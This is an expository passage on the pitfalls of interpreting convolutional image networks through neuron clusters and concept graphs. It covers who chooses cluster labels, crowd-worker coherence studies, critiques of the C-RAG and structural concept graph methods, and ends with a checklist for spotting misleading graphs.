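Clustering algorithms output only groups of numbers, so a person has to look at examples and name each group. Konforti and colleagues chose the tags on the pineapple graph themselves, knowing which class it explained. Someone who saw the "Grassy-head" patches without knowing the class might have written "spiky leaves". The choice matters because "Grassy-head" suggests that the network recognises a part of the fruit, while "spiky leaves" would also describe a yucca.

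The six positions printed for each word are the ones that fit it best. If 80 per cent of a word's positions show pineapple crowns and 20 per cent show lawn, the best six could easily all be crowns, and so could the best fifty. A random sample is more informative, because 14 randomly chosen positions would have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing the lawn (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044).

A label can also fit every member of a cluster and still be too broad. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most human evaluations of neuron descriptions check only whether a description fits the inputs that activate the neuron most, not whether other inputs that fit the description also activate it. Suppose 90 of a cluster's 100 positions show foliage, and the photographs contain 1,000 foliage positions. The label "foliage" is right for 90 per cent of the cluster, but the cluster contains only 9 per cent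 of the foliage positions. Someone who suppressed this cluster's node and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the network ignores foliage.

People can disagree about a label even when they agree on what the images have in common. In the user test in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, one participant rejected the label "curvy" for a set of images and proposed "sinusoidal". An arc of a circle is curvy but not sinusoidal, so running some arcs through the network would show which label is better.

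Automatic labelling means the analyst no longer chooses the words, but it also has limits. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes single neurons with words from the 20,000 most common in English. Three crowd workers rated each description on a five-point scale by how well it matched the neuron's ten most activating images. The researchers tested up to 200 neurons in each of five layers, in a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. On average the raters agreed with the descriptions, and agreement was highest in very early and very late layers. If clusters behave like neurons, labels are least reliable in the middle of the network, where parts such as "wheel on the road" form, and a list of single words could not express that combination.

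Human raters are another source of error. The 2026 supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports that crowd workers often make mistakes and may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise. A bird specialist might accept "primary feathers" where most raters would prefer "wing".

Some clusters have no single correct label. The supplement on disentangling neurons shows a neuron that responds most to rolls of toilet paper and to the faces of one breed of dog. Cao and colleagues handle such cases by dividing each neuron's example patches into groups with similar content before grouping the neurons. This neuron could then share a group with other dog-face neurons based on its dog patches alone. But Cao and colleagues define a neuron group's concept as the union of all the matching patches, so a person still has to find a name that covers them.

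### What people see in the groups

Park and colleagues tested NeuroCartography's neuron groups on 244 crowd workers in the United States, who made 3,374 judgements. Each task showed example patches for a set of six neurons. Usually five came from one group and the sixth was an intruder from elsewhere in the network, but about one set in seven was entirely random. The workers did not know how many intruders there were. They selected the neurons that belonged together, if any did, and described the group in a few words.

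| Source of the group | False-positive rate | Area under the curve | Similarity of workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Chosen by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Random neurons | 30.6% | – | – |

A false positive is a neuron that a worker included but that did not belong. The area under the curve is the probability that a real member received a larger share of votes than an intruder. Label similarity compares the meanings of different workers' descriptions, and labels for different groups had an average similarity of 0.30.

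So people recognise most of these groups and describe them in related terms, though groups chosen by hand are clearer. Park and colleagues take the 30.6 per cent as a sign of how easily people find patterns where none exist. An analyst who looks at 20 nodes should therefore expect to find convincing names for some meaningless ones.

The test was also fairly easy, because an intruder drawn from the whole network may come from a distant layer and look nothing like the others. The hard cases in a graph are neighbouring clusters in one layer, such as two kinds of fur. The area under the curve leaves out the workers who saw no group, so it overstates how coherent the groups seemed to the average participant. Park and colleagues had also picked one setting for the coherence of its patches, so a test of coherence was likely to favour the result.

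*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) tested a different kind of cluster. Its method, MAGE, finds the patch of each image where each channel in the last convolutional layer responds most, then uses k-means to group channels that respond in the same places. A second method hides parts of an image to find which ones matter to a group, then highlights them. The researchers showed 12 groups from two networks trained on cats and dogs to 24 people, 11 of whom were computer experts. For each group, participants saw 16 images and named the highlighted part of the animal. Most votes for each group went to one or two parts, most often the eyes and the muzzle. The researchers chose the images from rank 100 onwards out of 512, which avoids showing only the best examples.

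The same people then compared two networks. One was trained on only 100 photographs, of dark cats and beige dogs, so it could use colour as a shortcut. For each of eight pairs of visualisations, participants chose the network that seemed to highlight only the parts needed to tell cats from dogs. They picked the less biased network in 149 of 192 choices, or 77 per cent. The experts were right in 73 of 88 choices and the others in 76 of 104. Correct choices per pair ranged widely, from 14 to 24 out of 24.

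This is better evidence of usefulness than a coherence test would be, because the participants had to judge a network. It does not show that they noticed the colour bias. The biased network had far less training data and was less accurate, so its highlights may simply have looked wrong. A fairer comparison would use a second network trained on 100 photographs with the colours mixed. Participants could also have been asked what was wrong with the worse network, or how it would classify a beige cat.

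Neither study tested a graph. Park and colleagues' participants saw patches without the links between them, and MAGE uses one layer, so it has no links to show. The people who used CRAFT to predict a network's decisions also saw only concepts, and Kowal and colleagues report no human study. The evidence that people can recognise clusters is reasonably good, but none of this work measures the benefit of drawing edges between them.

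### Graphs whose nodes are something else

Readers may also misunderstand a graph because they assume that its nodes are clusters and its edges connect layers. Azam, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2025), in *Unified graph-based framework for visual explainability in convolutional neural networks*, present a "Causal Relational Attribution Graph", or C-RAG. They describe its nodes as "feature clusters" and the graph as hierarchical. Their published algorithm does something much simpler:

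1. Make two heatmaps of the image, one with Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, and one with integrated gradients, which scores pixels.
2. Cut both heatmaps into four quadrants. These are the nodes.
3. For each pair of quadrants, multiply the values at matching positions and average the products, separately for each heatmap.
4. Add the two averages, and draw an edge if the sum is above zero.

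The method does not group similar activity or draw edges from an earlier layer to a later one. Its edges also depend on the exact positions of high values. Suppose each quadrant has four positions, and the only nonzero value in each of the top two quadrants is a 4 in the upper left position. The average product of values at matching positions is 16/4 = 4. If the object on the right moves one position to the right, the 4s no longer line up and the average falls to zero, although the network may treat the photograph the same way. Azam and colleagues call the graph directed, but the product is the same in both directions, so the direction of the arrows has no meaning.

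Their equations instead multiply gradients of the class score with respect to the activations in two clusters. A reader who skipped the algorithm would probably picture something close to a Connectome.

The evaluation doesn't establish whether the edges are correct. C-RAG gets the best pixel-flipping score of four methods on ResNet18 (0.0364, against 0.0432 for integrated gradients, where lower is better), but pixel flipping tests a ranking of pixels rather than the graph's edges. Azam and colleagues also consider it a strength that explanations stay stable when they randomise the network's weights, although such stability normally counts as failing a randomisation test. Their main randomisation score cannot distinguish between the four methods, because on each network it is identical for all of them to four decimal places. They plan user studies but have not reported any.

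In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues use ACE, a clustering method, to find a few concepts per class, then connect every concept in an image to every other. In their graph for a fire engine, the nodes are the grill, the bumper, a wheel and the ladder. Each edge holds the positions of its two concepts in the image and a number for how much one depends on the other. These structural concept graphs do not link the layers of the convolutional network.

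The number on each edge comes from a second network, which takes the concept graphs as input and learns to reproduce the original network's predictions. An arrow from wheel to ladder therefore describes how the second network combines those concepts. Ge and colleagues strengthen the comparison by hiding one concept at a time during training and requiring the predictions to match in those cases too. Even so, two networks can compute the same predictions for these images in different ways. Training the second network again could also change the weights, which can be close together. In one fire-engine example, the two concepts that Ge and colleagues call the most discriminating have total weights of 1.115 and 1.124, and the next has 1.040.

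Two details affect what can become a node. Ge and colleagues first remove everything that Grad-CAM marks as unimportant, because ACE had mostly found background when it had only 50 photographs of ambulances. A background feature with a weak heatmap can therefore never appear in the graph, so its absence is not evidence that the network ignores it. They also write that a patch is accepted as a concept if its distance from the concept's average is larger than a threshold. They probably meant "smaller", but anyone who implemented the rule as printed would collect the patches that fit worst.

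### When two explanations disagree

Kowal and colleagues mention the "disagreement problem", in which several explanations of one model contradict each other, and call its solution an open question. They also warn that methods like theirs may give users a false sense of security.

Some graphs seem to contradict each other only because they define edges differently. If a structural concept graph has an arrow from wheel to ladder and a Connectome has no such edge, they can both be right, because the arrow describes how a second network uses two parts of an image, while a Connectome edge describes a step between layers. If two graphs use the same definitions and still differ, repeated runs will show whether the difference is larger than the method's own variation.

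If two graphs still disagree after both steps, the disagreement is about the network. When one graph links asphalt to "wheel on the road" and another does not, ablating the asphalt activity can help decide between them. Averaging the two graphs would be misleading, because it would produce a half-strength edge that neither method found.

Analysts can also hide disagreement between graphs without meaning to. If they build ten and publish only the one that is easiest to read, readers can't tell that it was chosen for that reason. Publishing the first graph, with the number of matches beside each node, avoids this.

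### Signs of a misleading graph

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The figure comes from a single run | Build it ten times and mark the nodes that return in fewer than eight runs |
| A concept the reader expected is missing | Look among the discarded clusters, and rebuild with a slightly lower cutoff |
| Two nodes in one layer look alike | Rebuild with fewer clusters and see whether they merge |
| Edge weights have no range | Recalculate them with other random images, or from another half of the photographs |
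| All the examples of a node look nearly identical | View 14 random members, and a few of those furthest from the centre |
| Every label names a part of the class | Ask someone who does not know the class to label the patches |
| A label is a broad word such as "background" | Collect new patches that fit the word, and count how many fall in the cluster |
| The nodes are the same areas in every image | Find the step that forms them, then shift the photograph slightly and rebuild |
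| Arrows connect parts of one image, with no layers named | Find out which network the edge weights come from |
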